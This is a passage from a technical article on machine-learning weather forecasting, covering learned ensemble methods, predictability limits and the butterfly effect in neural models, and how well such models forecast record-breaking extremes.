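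- With typical noise of 40 m/s, the value says almost nothing. The best guess under squared error is 20.2 m/s, close to the blurred forecast.
- With noise of 10 m/s, a storm has become more likely than not, and the best guess is 23.8 m/s.
- With noise of 4 m/s, a storm is almost certain, and the best guess is 29.9 m/s.

At each stage, the network predicts an average over fewer possibilities, until only one is left. Different starting noise would have led to 10 m/s instead.

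In the forecasts of Typhoon Hagibis, individual GenCast members were sharp both one day and 15 days ahead, and their energy spectra closely matched ERA5's. The members were nearly identical at one day, but their typhoon tracks differed widely at longer lead times. An ensemble should express uncertainty through such differences between sharp forecasts.

Price and colleagues also tried the less compute-intensive approach of running GraphCast from many slightly different starting states. These small changes don't restore the detail that GraphCast smooths out, and the resulting ensemble was consistently overconfident. Its spread was smaller than its typical error, even after they added random disturbances. It beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, ENS, on only 27% of targets, mostly at short lead times.

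The drawback of diffusion is its cost, because each refinement needs a full run of the network.

### Training directly on the CRPS

AIFS ENS and the WeatherNext models generate each forecast step in a single run of the network, with random numbers as an extra input. Training runs the network at least twice on the same example with different random numbers, then scores the resulting small ensemble with the CRPS. If the network ignored the random numbers, the gap between members, which the CRPS rewards, would be zero, so training pushes the network to turn them into realistic differences between forecasts.

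A transformer rescales its internal numbers many times during a run, using trained factors. In AIFS ENS, the model described in *AIFS-CRPS*, random numbers adjust these factors, with an independent set at each of the 40,320 points on the network's internal grid. The full-resolution version was trained with two ensemble members, first on single six-hour steps and later on rollouts of up to three days. Unlike an AIFS trained on squared error, it didn't lose small-scale energy as the forecast went on.

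ECMWF's AIFS ensemble at first produced too much fine detail. Like GraphCast, AIFS predicts the change over six hours and adds it to the current map. When a storm moves, the predicted change has to erase the storm exactly from its old position. Any error leaves a faint remnant, and after 50 steps the contour lines on a pressure map had become wiggly. ECMWF fixed this by blurring the current map to a grid of about 310 km before adding the change. This removed the fine remnants, so the network had to redraw the small detail at every step. A slight excess of fine detail remains, but it no longer grows much with lead time.

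The ensemble's spread was also too large for some variables, including the height of the 500-hectopascal surface outside the tropics. In daily use, AIFS ENS starts from the same disturbed states as ENS, and ECMWF had tuned those disturbances for its physics-based model. In training, every member started from the same undisturbed ERA5 state, so the network had probably already learned to include some uncertainty about the starting point in its own noise. In early tests, changing the size of the disturbances made the spread match the error more closely.

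Google DeepMind's Functional Generative Network (FGN), described in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025), uses far less noise. It underlies WeatherNext 2 and 3. At each forecast step, each ensemble member receives just 32 random numbers for the entire globe, and these numbers adjust the network's internal scaling in the same way everywhere. This amounts to running a slightly different network each time. ECMWF's physics-based ensemble does something similar when it varies its parametrizations during a run.

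FGN uses the same mesh as GraphCast. It produces a 15-day forecast in just under a minute, eight times faster than GenCast, even though its six-hour steps require it to produce twice as many maps. Its CRPS was also 6.5% lower than GenCast's on average.

### Uncertainty about the model itself

Random numbers inside a network can represent uncertainty about the weather, but they are worse at representing the chance that the network itself is wrong. The network learned from a limited archive, and another training run would have produced a somewhat different forecaster. Alet and colleagues therefore train four networks from different random starting parameters, and each produces 14 of the 56 ensemble members. The team replaced one network after noticing, from energy spectra on validation data, that some of its forecasts became unstable.

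Training several networks is expensive, and WeatherNext 3 is larger than its predecessor. Rasp and colleagues trained only two seeds for it and added a technique they call epistemic dropout. Ordinary dropout randomly switches off some of a network's internal values, so each choice, or mask, leaves a slightly different thinned network. WeatherNext 3 uses the masks differently in training and in forecasting:

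- In training, all members of a small ensemble share one mask. The mask can't create differences between them, so each thinned network has to learn to produce a good ensemble by itself.
- In forecasting, every member gets a new mask at every time step, so the differences between thinned networks add to the spread.

The extra spread compensates for overconfidence that comes from training. A network learns how uncertain to be from its errors on the training data, which are smaller than its errors on new weather. If its typical temperature error is 1.5 °C in training and 1.7 °C on new weather, an ensemble with a spread of 1.5 °C is overconfident. Larger networks tend to fit their training data more closely, which widens the gap. Rasp and colleagues report that epistemic dropout was important for keeping enough spread. But WeatherNext 3's ensemble is still too narrow for the strength and size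 of tropical cyclones, more so than WeatherNext 2's.

### Can separate scores produce coherent weather?

FGN and AIFS ENS train on a CRPS calculated separately for each variable at each location. Nothing in that score checks whether the values at different places fit together. Consider three ensembles for the two towns:

- In the first, every member sends the storm to exactly one town, as in reality.
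- In the second, the towns are independent. A quarter of the members have storms in both towns and a quarter have none.
- In the third, half the members have storms in both towns and half have none.

In all three, each town has a 50% chance of 30 m/s, so the expected CRPS at each town is 5. Training on that score alone does not favor the first.

One way to tell the ensembles apart is to average the wind over both towns before scoring. The true average is always 20 m/s. The first ensemble always predicts 20 m/s, so it scores 0. The second predicts 10, 20 or 30 m/s and scores 1.25, and the third predicts 10 or 30 m/s and scores 5. Researchers call this score a pooled CRPS.

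FGN does well on that test. Alet and colleagues pooled forecasts over areas 120 to 3,828 km across, taking the average or the maximum in each. FGN scored 8.7% better than GenCast on averages and 7.5% better on maximums, although GenCast trains on whole maps at once. FGN also did better on quantities that combine several outputs, such as wind speed and the thickness of the air layer between the 300- and 500-hectopascal levels. A smaller version with one seed and no rollout training still beat GenCast in most of these comparisons.

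These results are good evidence against gross incoherence, but they don't isolate coherence, because a model that forecasts each point more accurately will usually have better pooled scores too. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) provides a more independent check by applying the energy score, a version of the CRPS that compares whole maps, to temperature forecasts over land in 2022. GenCast and WeatherNext 2 both beat ENS, though ENS was easier to beat in one respect, since its spread at short lead times was only 65–70% of what it should have been given its errors.

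Alet and colleagues speculate that FGN's forecasts are coherent because the model uses so little noise. Its output has 87 million values but only 32 random numbers to vary them, and the network applies the same rules everywhere. They suspect that under these conditions, the easiest way to get the spread right at every location is to learn how the locations vary together. Shared noise also makes the third ensemble above possible, in which one random number determines whether storms hit both towns or neither.

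WeatherNext 3 has this kind of fault. In its special output for weather stations, Rasp and colleagues found that an individual member tends to be too warm or too cold over the whole globe. The bias changes every six hours, when the network draws new random numbers, and a member's temperature can jump then. Each location gets a sensible range of temperatures, but within a member, temperatures at different locations vary together far too much. Summing temperatures over a continent to estimate electricity demand would therefore give too wide a range.

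Individual members also show faint honeycomb patterns that follow the mesh. In FGN they appear mainly in humidity high in the atmosphere, and in WeatherNext 3 they are worst in rain and in the station output. Alet and colleagues suggest that 32 random numbers may tie neighbouring points together too tightly, and that using slightly more might remove the patterns. Google's *Benefits and limitations*, a guide for users of the models, argues that the forecasts remain widely usable because most applications rely on ensemble statistics, such as the chance that a wind exceeds some limit. That is reasonable for a single place and time, but less reassuring for anyone who feeds individual members into another model that depends on how weather develops across an area. Rain is a partial exception. WeatherNext 3's pooled rain scores showed no systematic decline relative to ENS as the areas grew, though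 the reference was a satellite estimate that the model had also trained on.

It is also unclear whether the detail in learned ensembles evolves realistically. In large-scale weather, which moves mostly in flat layers, energy tends to pass from smaller eddies to larger ones. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, tested whether learned ensembles reproduce this transfer, using 50-member forecasts from GenCast, AIFS ENS, Nvidia's FourCastNet 3 and NeuralGCM. NeuralGCM is a hybrid that solves physical equations for the large-scale flow and uses a neural network for the rest.

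The three purely learned models, GenCast, AIFS ENS and FourCastNet 3, had realistic amounts of wind energy at each wavelength, unlike models trained to minimize squared error. The way that energy changed over time was less realistic. Over four and a half days, ENS lost energy at wavelengths below about 400 km. At those wavelengths, energy built up in GenCast and AIFS ENS and fluctuated around its starting level in FourCastNet 3. NeuralGCM lost energy as expected, but had too little of it at short wavelengths.

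GenCast trains on whole maps and AIFS ENS on separate locations, so the scoring method can't be the whole explanation. Chen and colleagues suspect the noise, because both models use independent random numbers at each point. FourCastNet 3 uses noise that varies smoothly across the globe, and its training directly rewards realistic larger patterns by combining the CRPS at each location with a CRPS for each wave in the map. But Chen and colleagues studied only one starting date, 26 June 2021, and inferred the movement of energy from how much was present at each wavelength. Some of the decline in ENS may also be random noise in its starting states dying away, which would make the learned models look worse than they are.

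## Does chaos limit learned models as it limits physical ones?

Learned models are chaotic too. When the starting errors are as large as today's, their forecasts worsen at about the same rate as physics-based ones. In physics-based simulations, even a tiny starting error ruins the forecast after about two weeks. In several learned models, however, shrinking the error keeps extending how far ahead they can forecast, and the learned models that do show a limit seem to show it for the wrong reason.

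### Chaos in three equations

In 1963 Lorenz published a drastically simplified model of a fluid layer heated from below. Its three variables are the speed of the overturning (x), the temperature difference between rising and sinking fluid (y), and how far the vertical temperature profile departs from an even gradient (z).

- dx/dt = σ(y − x)
- dy/dt = x(r − z) − y
- dz/dt = xy − bz

The constant σ describes the fluid, b describes the shape of the overturning cells, and r measures the heating. According to lecture notes from ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, steady overturning becomes unstable as r increases and gives way to chaotic motion, though the motion is periodic within some ranges of r. Lorenz chose σ = 10 and b = 8/3, for which steady overturning becomes unstable above r ≈ 24.7, and set r to 28.

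The equations contain nothing random, so two runs that start from identical numbers always agree. If the starting numbers differ by one part in a million, the runs stay close for a while and then lose all resemblance, which is called sensitive dependence on initial conditions. On average, the gap doubles about every 0.8 units of model time until it is as wide as the system's whole range.

Suppose a forecast's error starts at ε, doubles every d days, and makes the forecast useless once it reaches E. The forecast then lasts for

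T = d × log₂(E/ε)

If a forecast starts with an error of 0.5 °C that doubles every two days, it lasts eight days before the error reaches a limit of 8 °C. Halving the starting error to 0.25 °C adds one doubling, or two days. Cutting it about a thousandfold adds ten doublings, or 20 days. With a fixed doubling time, better observations lengthen forecasts slowly, but reducing the error always helps, however small it already is.

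Lorenz (1982) later noted that the weather's failure to repeat itself proves this kind of instability but doesn't show how far ahead forecasts must fail. Early estimates of that limit came from running simple models twice from slightly different states. According to Lorenz (1975), those crude models were useful because they represented fairly well how the wind carries heat, moisture and its own momentum (advection).

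### Why smaller errors may stop helping

The 1963 system has only three variables, while the atmosphere has eddies of every size, and the small ones change much faster than the large ones. In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, Lorenz (1969) proposed that some fluids of this kind follow exact laws, yet observers could not tell them from fluids that behave partly at random.

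According to this argument, a forecast that misplaces a few small eddies gets them completely wrong within about the time they take to turn over. The wrongly forecast eddies then push eddies twice their size in the wrong direction, and the error spreads to larger and larger eddies until it reaches the largest weather systems.

An eddy's turnover time is its size L divided by its speed v. In ordinary turbulence, where large eddies break up into smaller ones and pass on energy at a steady rate, v is proportional to L^(1/3). The turnover time is then proportional to L/L^(1/3) = L^(2/3), so halving the size multiplies it by 2^(−2/3), or 0.63. If τ is the turnover time of the largest eddies, an error that starts in infinitely small eddies reaches them after

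τ (1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + …) = τ / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7 τ

For illustration, take τ as five days for systems 4,000 km across.

| Size of the eddies where the error starts | Their turnover time | Time until the error spoils the 4,000 km systems |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 km | 5.0 days | 5.0 days |
| 2,000 km | 3.1 days | 8.1 days |
| 1,000 km | 2.0 days | 10.1 days |
| 500 km | 1.3 days | 11.4 days |
| 250 km | 19 hours | 12.2 days |
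| 31 km | 5 hours | 13.2 days |
| Infinitely small | 0 | 13.5 days |

Mapping the atmosphere perfectly down to 500 km instead of 1,000 km would add more than a day to the forecast, but eliminating every error in eddies smaller than 31 km would add only about eight hours. In its stricter sense, the butterfly effect means that there is a finite limit to how far ahead weather can be forecast, however small the starting error.

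The result depends on the power of 2/3. If eddies of all sizes took five days to turn over, every halving of the size would add another five days, and the total would grow without limit. The main objection to Lorenz's paper on these grounds, made in *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* (Rotunno and Snyder, 2008), is that he used equations for two-dimensional flow but emphasised results for a distribution of energy that such flow doesn't have. When Rotunno and Snyder paired each kind of flow with its proper distribution, two-dimensional flow had unlimited predictability, while a second kind of flow, in which small eddies turn over faster, had limited predictability.

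In the real atmosphere, energy at scales above about 400 km is distributed much as in two-dimensional flow, while energy at smaller scales follows the pattern that gives the 2/3 power. The sum over the small scales therefore still converges, which makes the limit finite, but large weather systems mostly determine how long it is. *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) argues from equations for two-dimensional flow that interactions among many eddies can make large-scale motion more predictable.

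### Two weeks, and where the figure comes from

Practical predictability is how far ahead forecasts work with today's models and observations, while intrinsic predictability is how far ahead they could work with a perfect model and almost no starting error. Single learned forecasts of the 500-hectopascal height currently stay useful for a little over nine days by the usual 60% correlation standard.

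Nobody can measure the intrinsic limit directly, since that would require a second Earth that differs from ours by one small disturbance. Instead, researchers run a model twice from almost identical states and measure how long the runs take to diverge. This method assumes that small differences grow in the model as they would in the atmosphere.

The familiar two-week figure predates Lorenz's 1969 paper. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, in which errors in an early global model doubled every five days. At that rate, an error of 1 °C grows to 8 °C in 15 days.

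Modern simulations use a different method but give similar figures. Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2019 that cutting today's starting errors to a tenth would extend skilful mid-latitude forecasts to about 15 days. In simulations detailed enough to form their own thunderstorms, errors levelled off after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. These figures differ partly because they rest on different definitions of when a forecast has failed.

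The same simulations show how a tiny error spreads, a process Tobias Selz and George Craig summarise in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026). The error first grows very quickly in thunderstorms, where condensing water releases heat, and within 6 to 12 hours the two runs have unrelated clouds. Air flowing out of the storms and waves in the surrounding air then carry the differences over wider areas. Finally, the differences grow with the highs and lows of ordinary weather, doubling about once a day.

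Real forecasts skip most of this process, because their starting errors already affect the large systems. Selz and Craig estimate that when starting errors exceed about 10% of today's level, errors in large systems grow directly and overwhelm those spreading up from the clouds. Durran and Gingrich (2014) found a similar pattern in ensemble forecasts of two winter storms, where the starting errors were largest at the longest wavelengths. This suggests that large-scale errors often limit even regional forecasts.

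### Testing learned models with tiny errors

Selz and Craig first ran this test on a learned model in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2023). They compared Pangu-Weather with ICON, a physics-based model from Germany, starting both on 26 June 2021, a day with strong thunderstorms over North America. Each experiment had five forecasts with different starting states, and the differences came from ECMWF's estimates of the error in its own analysis. One set of experiments used these differences at full size, and the other used them at a thousandth of that size.

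The spread among the five forecasts is the variance of the wind at about 9 km altitude. With full-size differences in starting conditions, the models gave roughly similar results. Pangu-Weather's spread fell somewhat on the first day, then grew at a realistic rate, and was about half as large as ICON's after three days.

When the starting conditions differed only slightly, ICON's spread grew very rapidly within hours. Pangu-Weather's grew only 3.1-fold in three days and ended about 100,000 times smaller than ICON's. Pangu-Weather's spread also appeared in the wrong places. Its map of uncertainty was much the same for tiny differences as for full-size ones, with a correlation of 0.74, while ICON's two maps had little in common. Yet both models forecast the wind about equally well, with errors of 4.6 to 4.9 m/s after three days.

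The main evidence comes from a single starting date because the physics-based reference takes so much computing time. The five ICON runs, on a 2.5 km grid fine enough to simulate thunderstorms directly, took 1.3 million processor-core hours, compared with 16 for the five Pangu-Weather runs.

The 2026 study repeated the test with Pangu-Weather, Aurora, FourCastNet, GraphCast, GenCast and NeuralGCM. Because Pangu-Weather's maps are smoother than ICON's, Selz and Craig ran ICON on grids as coarse as 80 km, which gave it about as much detail as most of the learned models. Even the coarse ICON runs showed fast early growth, so missing detail in the forecast maps can't fully explain the failure.

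GraphCast showed fast growth, unlike Pangu-Weather and Aurora, and at first this looked like a success. To look for a limit, Selz and Craig varied the size of the starting differences from 100% to 0.1% and counted the days until the spread reached a quarter of its eventual maximum. As the starting differences shrank, that time approached a ceiling of about 12 to 13 days in ICON. In GraphCast the ceiling was about 15 days on a graphics chip (GPU) and 17 on an ordinary processor (CPU). Pangu-Weather and Aurora gained time steadily with every reduction, as in the formula for simple doubling.

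GraphCast's limit seems to come from rounding. Graphics chips often run neural networks with few digits per number, and the rounding errors can be larger than the tiny differences between the forecasts' starting conditions. The extra spread between forecasts was scattered around the globe instead of clustering where it rained. On an ordinary processor, the fast growth in spread disappeared in FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, and GraphCast's spread was about five times smaller. This dependence on the chip suggests that the extra spread is not a real property of the weather.

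Ensemble models need a different test, because their random numbers already create large differences between members. Selz and Craig kept GenCast's random numbers the same in every run and changed only the starting state. The differences between runs grew weakly at first, and this growth looked like noise. Chen and colleagues let the random numbers vary when they tested four learned ensembles, all started from the same date in June 2021.

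For weather patterns about 4,000 km across or larger, the spread in all four models grew at about the right rate. At around 400 km, the three purely learned ensembles and ECMWF's all started with about as much spread as such patterns can have. This is realistic for operational forecasts, but it means we can't tell whether a tiny error would grow quickly. NeuralGCM started with too little spread at that size, less than a tenth of ECMWF's, and did not catch up.

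### How a model can forecast well without the butterfly effect

A toy model shows why this failure barely affects today's scores. Measure error in units of today's starting error, and suppose a forecast becomes useless when its error reaches 32. Every two days the error doubles, and thunderstorms add 0.05:

e → 2e + 0.05

A learned model that misses the thunderstorms' contribution would follow e → 2e instead.

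| Starting error | Days until useless, with the thunderstorm term | Days until useless, without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (today) | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| 0.1 | 15.5 | 16.6 |
| 0.01 | 18.1 | 23.3 |
| 0.001 | 18.6 | 29.9 |
| 0 | 18.6 | no limit |

The two rules are almost indistinguishable at today's error level and diverge only when the starting error is far smaller than any weather service can achieve. The 18.6-day limit is meaningless because it depends on the made-up constants.

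The learned models in this test behave like Lorenz's 1963 system, in which errors of every size grow at the same rate. They are chaotic, but they lack the fast small-scale motions that produce the predictability limit Lorenz described in 1969. Researchers disagree about why the models don't learn these motions in training.

Selz and Craig attribute the failure to inaccurate training data. The errors in an analysis are a thousand times larger than the tiny differences in their test, so a network trained on analyses has no examples of how tiny errors grow. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute it to coarse-graining, which leaves small and fast motions out of the training data. They found the same failure in networks trained on output from a simple climate model and on the Lorenz 96 equations, neither of which involves data assimilation. When they added the missing small motions to the Lorenz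 96 training data, fast error growth appeared, although the networks were still trained on the same squared-error loss. The blurring caused by that loss is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the failure.

Pangu-Weather's separately trained one-hour version offers some support for the coarse-graining explanation. Its errors grow fastest at small scales and spread to larger ones, as expected, while the 24-hour version's do not. But the one-hour version is also far less accurate, it generates more variation at the smallest scales than ERA5 contains, and its early error growth doesn't reliably occur where it rains. Some of its apparent butterfly effect may therefore be an artifact of the model's flaws.

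The butterfly effect hardly matters to today's forecasts, though there may be exceptions. Selz and Craig suggest that small-scale errors could be more important when widespread thunderstorms break out over North America, or when a hurricane moves into the middle latitudes and becomes an ordinary storm. Physics-based forecasts for places downstream sometimes fail badly in these situations. Nobody has yet shown that learned models handle them worse because they lack this error growth.

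### Thirty-day forecasts made with hindsight

If learned models are right about small errors, much longer forecasts should be possible from a better starting state. Vonich and Hakim's 2025 study looked for such states. They used a version of GraphCast with a one-degree grid and, for each date, searched for the starting state x that would lead to the weather that actually followed:

x ← x − η ∂L/∂x

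Here L is GraphCast's usual training loss, measured against ERA5 over the following days, and η sets the size of each change. Like 4D-Var, the search adjusts the starting state and keeps the model fixed, but it uses much longer windows. Vonich and Hakim lengthened the window in steps to 14 days, and to 32 days for some dates.

They did this for 732 starting times, two a day throughout 2020. At ten days, the adjusted forecasts had 77% to 91% less squared error than forecasts from unadjusted ERA5 states. The average reduction was 86%, which corresponds to an RMSE about 63% lower. For 61 of the dates, they extended the search to 32 days. Those forecasts of the 500-hectopascal height kept a correlation above 60% for 27.5 days and remained significantly better than the unadjusted forecasts until day 33. The strength of the predicted weather patterns stayed close to ERA5's for most variables, so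 the gains did not come from blurring.

None of these were forecasts in the ordinary sense, because the search used the weather it was supposed to predict. Vonich and Hakim claim that such starting states exist, but acknowledge that they have no method for finding them in advance. They argue that if errors from thunderstorms ruined large-scale forecasts within two weeks, no starting state in a smooth model should be able to follow the real atmosphere for a month. They conclude that small-scale errors may affect the large scales only weakly.

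Some of the evidence suggests that such a forecast would be hard to make. In GraphCast, small differences between starting states shrink at first, then double about once a day. With 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven significant digits, the search for better starting states stopped helping beyond 14 days because the necessary adjustments became too fine. Longer windows needed 64-bit numbers, which hold about 16 digits, far more precision than any thermometer or satellite provides. A starting state that produces a good 30-day forecast could therefore exist even if nobody could ever find it from observations.

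The adjusted states might instead compensate for GraphCast's own faults. To check, Vonich and Hakim gave the 732 adjusted states to Pangu-Weather. Its improvement was largest at four days, where its squared error fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Part of this gap arises because Pangu-Weather takes one weather map as input where GraphCast takes two, and needs a finer grid. But if the search had mainly found a more accurate atmospheric state, most of the benefit should have carried over to Pangu-Weather.

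Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, examined this problem on 36 dates in 2017. This time they left the starting state unchanged and adjusted the model separately for each date. They used low-rank adaptation, which adds a correction to a table of parameters by multiplying two much smaller tables. A 512 by 512 table has 262,144 entries, but the simplest correction of this kind has only 512 + 512 = 1,024 adjustable numbers. Correcting 64 of GraphCast's tables this way took 90,112 numbers, about 0.25% of its parameters.

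This small change to the model cut the ten-day error by 86%, about as much as adjusting the starting state had. Adjusting both together helped little more than adjusting either alone. So a better fit to the following days' weather can't show whether the original error came from the starting state or the model.

They then let the search change the starting state only if the change also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. Other improvements went into the correction to GraphCast. The table gives the average reduction in the error of the 500-hectopascal height over ten days. Without this check, the combined result varied slightly with how strongly the search favoured changing the starting state over changing the model.

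| What the forecast uses | Without the referee | With the referee |
|---|---|---|
| GraphCast, adjusted starting state only | 79% | 31% |
| Pangu-Weather, same starting state | 14% | 21% |
| GraphCast, starting state and model correction | 74–80% | 75% |

Much of the original gain therefore seems to have been specific to GraphCast. The rest, which helps both models, may be a real improvement to the analysis, but both models trained on the same reanalysis and could share its errors. The model correction made GraphCast's five-day forecast 9% worse when used without its matching starting state, so it seems to have fitted one stretch of weather rather than repaired a general fault.

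In the last experiment, GraphCast received a separate correction for each day of the forecast, and its loss fell by 87%, more than with any fixed adjustment. With enough freedom, the procedure can match a known sequence of weather even if the atmosphere is not predictable that far ahead. Vonich and Hakim write that this makes them less certain of their earlier interpretation that the 30-day result shows a longer intrinsic limit on predictability.

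Selz and Craig had already taken the opposite view to the 2025 paper. They consider physics-based models more reliable on this question, since learned models give inconsistent results that can change with the hardware. Physics-based results also come from simulations, and depend on how well the models represent thunderstorms and their effects. But they are the better guide for now, because they agree with each other across grids from 2.5 to 80 km, at least in the early growth of errors, and meteorologists understand the process behind them.

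*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) proposes on theoretical grounds that the two-week limit applies to predicting the complete state of the atmosphere, while slow, planet-sized waves can remain predictable for longer. This is plausible on general grounds, but it doesn't make the 30-day result credible, because the 2026 experiments cast doubt on whether that result reflects the atmosphere at all.

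### What remains predictable after two weeks

Weather services issue forecasts for three to six weeks ahead, which they call sub-seasonal. These forecasts give the chance that a whole week will be warmer, colder, wetter or drier than usual, rather than predicting the weather on a particular day. They rely on parts of the climate system that change more slowly than the weather.

The ocean is the largest of these. The entire column of air above a square metre of sea holds only as much heat, per degree of warming, as the top 2.5 metres of water. A layer of unusually warm water 50 metres deep therefore has 20 times the heat capacity of the air above it, and can keep influencing that air for weeks or months. Soil moisture has a similar effect. Much of the sun's energy goes into evaporating water when the ground is wet, but heats the air when the ground is dry, so a dry spring makes hot weeks in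 summer more likely.

The Madden-Julian Oscillation is a slow pattern in the tropical atmosphere, a region of heavy thunderstorms thousands of kilometres wide that usually forms over the Indian Ocean and drifts east towards the Pacific at about 5 m/s. The cycle typically repeats after 30 to 60 days. The region moves about 6,000 km in two weeks, so its position today helps to predict where heavy rain is likely later in the month. The heat released by the storms also disturbs the jet streams, which affects weather in the middle latitudes.

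GraphCast's inputs do not include sea temperatures or soil moisture, so it can use the memory they hold only through their effects on the atmosphere. Systems designed for longer ranges have done better. According to a 2024 paper by its developers, FuXi-S2S, a learned model for forecasts up to six weeks ahead, predicted the Madden-Julian Oscillation skilfully for 36 days, compared with 30 for ECMWF's physics-based system.

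Messori and colleagues conclude that learned models are increasingly competitive with physics-based ones beyond two weeks, but forecasts of extremes at this range remain generally poor. In one of the studies they review, random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, predicted central European heatwaves about as well as the average of ECMWF's ensemble, but did poorly on the most extreme values. In the western United States, learned models had better average scores than a group of physics-based ones. Most of their biggest misses came in cold waves, though, and the physics-based models handled those fairly well.

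FuXi-S2S predicted cold spells in Europe and Asia three to four weeks ahead, further than physics-based systems could. It did less well when the cold came from an unusual circulation pattern with few counterparts in its training data. Sub-seasonal training data are scarce because forty years contain only a few hundred cycles of the Madden-Julian Oscillation and about forty winters.

The butterfly effect's absence from learned models may matter more in a sub-seasonal forecast than in a ten-day one. Such a forecast consists almost entirely of probabilities, so its value depends on whether the ensemble spreads by the right amount over several weeks. Hassanzadeh and colleagues raise this as an open question for learned models.

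Developers can also keep adjusting a model until it does well on tests of past years. In August 2025 ECMWF opened a real-time competition, the AI Weather Quest, which prevents this. Every week, teams submit global forecasts of temperature, pressure and rain for two periods, roughly three and four weeks ahead. They give the probability that each variable will fall into each fifth of its usual range at each place, and the scoring compares these probabilities with a forecast of 20% for every fifth. A 13-week round still gives each team only 13 forecasts per period, and consecutive weeks often share the same ocean temperatures and the same phase of the Madden-Julian Oscillation. Luck can therefore decide the ranking in a single round, and it takes several seasons to identify the better model.

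## Can a learned model forecast weather more extreme than any it has seen?

The newest learned models can forecast temperatures more extreme than any they have seen. In tests on 2022, learned ensembles predicted record heat better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, ENS. Learned models that produce a single forecast tend to underestimate records, and researchers disagree about how much of this is due to a failure to extrapolate and how much to the scoring. The evidence is thinner or less favourable for wind, rain and the strongest tropical cyclones.

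Learned models may be unreliable for weather more extreme than any in the past few decades, because training doesn't check their output beyond that range. The equations in a physics-based model aren't limited to that range, although its parametrizations may work less well in unusual conditions. The question is becoming more urgent because, as Van Velthoven and colleagues note, hot records on land are now broken several times more often than they would be in a stable climate.

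### Training without the extremes

Messori and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment with Lorenz's three-equation system, whose states stay on a winding three-dimensional shape called its attractor. When Scher and Messori trained a neural network on the whole attractor, it reproduced the shape almost perfectly, but when they withheld part of the attractor from training, the network did very poorly on that part.

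Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, ran a similar test on FourCastNet. A gray swan is a physically possible event so rare that the archive has no example of it. To create gray swans artificially, they removed every global map from 1979 to 2015 in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This took out a quarter of the training data and roughly all tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5, the three strongest of the five hurricane categories. They also trained other versions for comparison, then tested all the versions on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

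| Maps removed from training | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| None | Storms intensify, but somewhat too little |
| A random quarter, none with strong cyclones | About the same |
| All those with strong cyclones | Intensification slows sharply near 988 hectopascals and barely gets below 980 |
| Those with strong cyclones in one ocean basin | Storms in that basin intensify, many to below 970 hectopascals |

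In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds strengthened by 140 km/h in a day. Nearly all of the 255 forecasts from the version trained on the full archive reached a central pressure of 970 hectopascals, roughly the Category 5 level in ERA5, though about a day late. The version trained without strong cyclones at first predicted that Lee would weaken, and it kept the storm's pressure above 980 hectopascals for all five days. It also predicted weakening for other storms that began the forecast stronger than any in its training data.

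This version did about as well as the others on average global scores, storm tracks and weaker cyclones, so an ordinary evaluation would have missed the problem.

The reduced archive still contained many lows below 988 hectopascals outside the tropics, but they didn't help. Storms in the middle latitudes get their energy from temperature contrasts, and their winds can be modest even when the pressure is very low. Tropical cyclones get their energy from the heat released by condensing water, and their winds strengthen markedly as the pressure falls. The network apparently needed examples in which pressure and wind were related as they are in tropical cyclones.

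The experiment covers one older model and one kind of event. It is also a severe test, because the network had to forecast Category 5 storms after training on none stronger than Category 2. Most new weather records exceed the previous one by much less.

### A census of broken records

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested learned models on records that actually fell. For each grid cell s and calendar month m, they found the highest value in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017:

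r(s, m) = max x(s, t), over all times t in month m of those years

Any later value above r(s, m) counts as a record. For cold records, the threshold is the lowest value instead. Because each month has its own threshold, a mild January day can be a heat record if it is warmer than every earlier January day.

The tests covered forecasts for 2018 and 2020. In 2020, land areas outside Antarctica had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. These areas have 244,450 grid cells with two values a day, so about one value in 1,100 was a heat record. The number of separate events is far smaller, because one heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells for several days.

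Over all the data for 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had a lower RMSE than HRES for temperature at most lead times, and so did Pangu-Weather for wind. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES was more accurate than all three models at nearly all lead times, by the widest margin in the first few days. The results for 2018 were similar. HRES was also more accurate on these records when Zhang and colleagues ran GraphCast and Pangu-Weather from ECMWF's operational analysis and scored all the forecasts against it.

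The learned models predicted too few records, and the ones they did predict were too mild. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record fell, as if the forecasts were loosely capped near the highest value in the archive. HRES was much less biased. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the learned models have a structural problem with extrapolation. GraphCast even had a slight advantage, because the version that forecast 2020 was trained on data up to 2019, including any records set in 2018 and 2019.

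### The forecaster's dilemma

Critics of this result first raise what statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. A test that scores only the events that turned out to be extreme favours whoever predicts extremes most often.

Suppose a town's record high is 38 °C and ten days have the same outlook. One day will reach 40 °C and the other nine will reach 36 °C, but nobody can tell in advance which day will be hotter.

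| Forecast for each day | RMSE on the record day | RMSE over all ten days |
|---|---|---|
| 36.4 °C, the conditional mean | 3.6 °C | 1.2 °C |
| 40 °C every time | 0 °C | 3.8 °C |
| A random draw, with a 10% chance of 40 °C and a 90% chance of 36 °C | 3.8 °C | 1.7 °C |

Someone who predicts 40 °C every day gets a perfect score on the record day, even though the forecast is useless.

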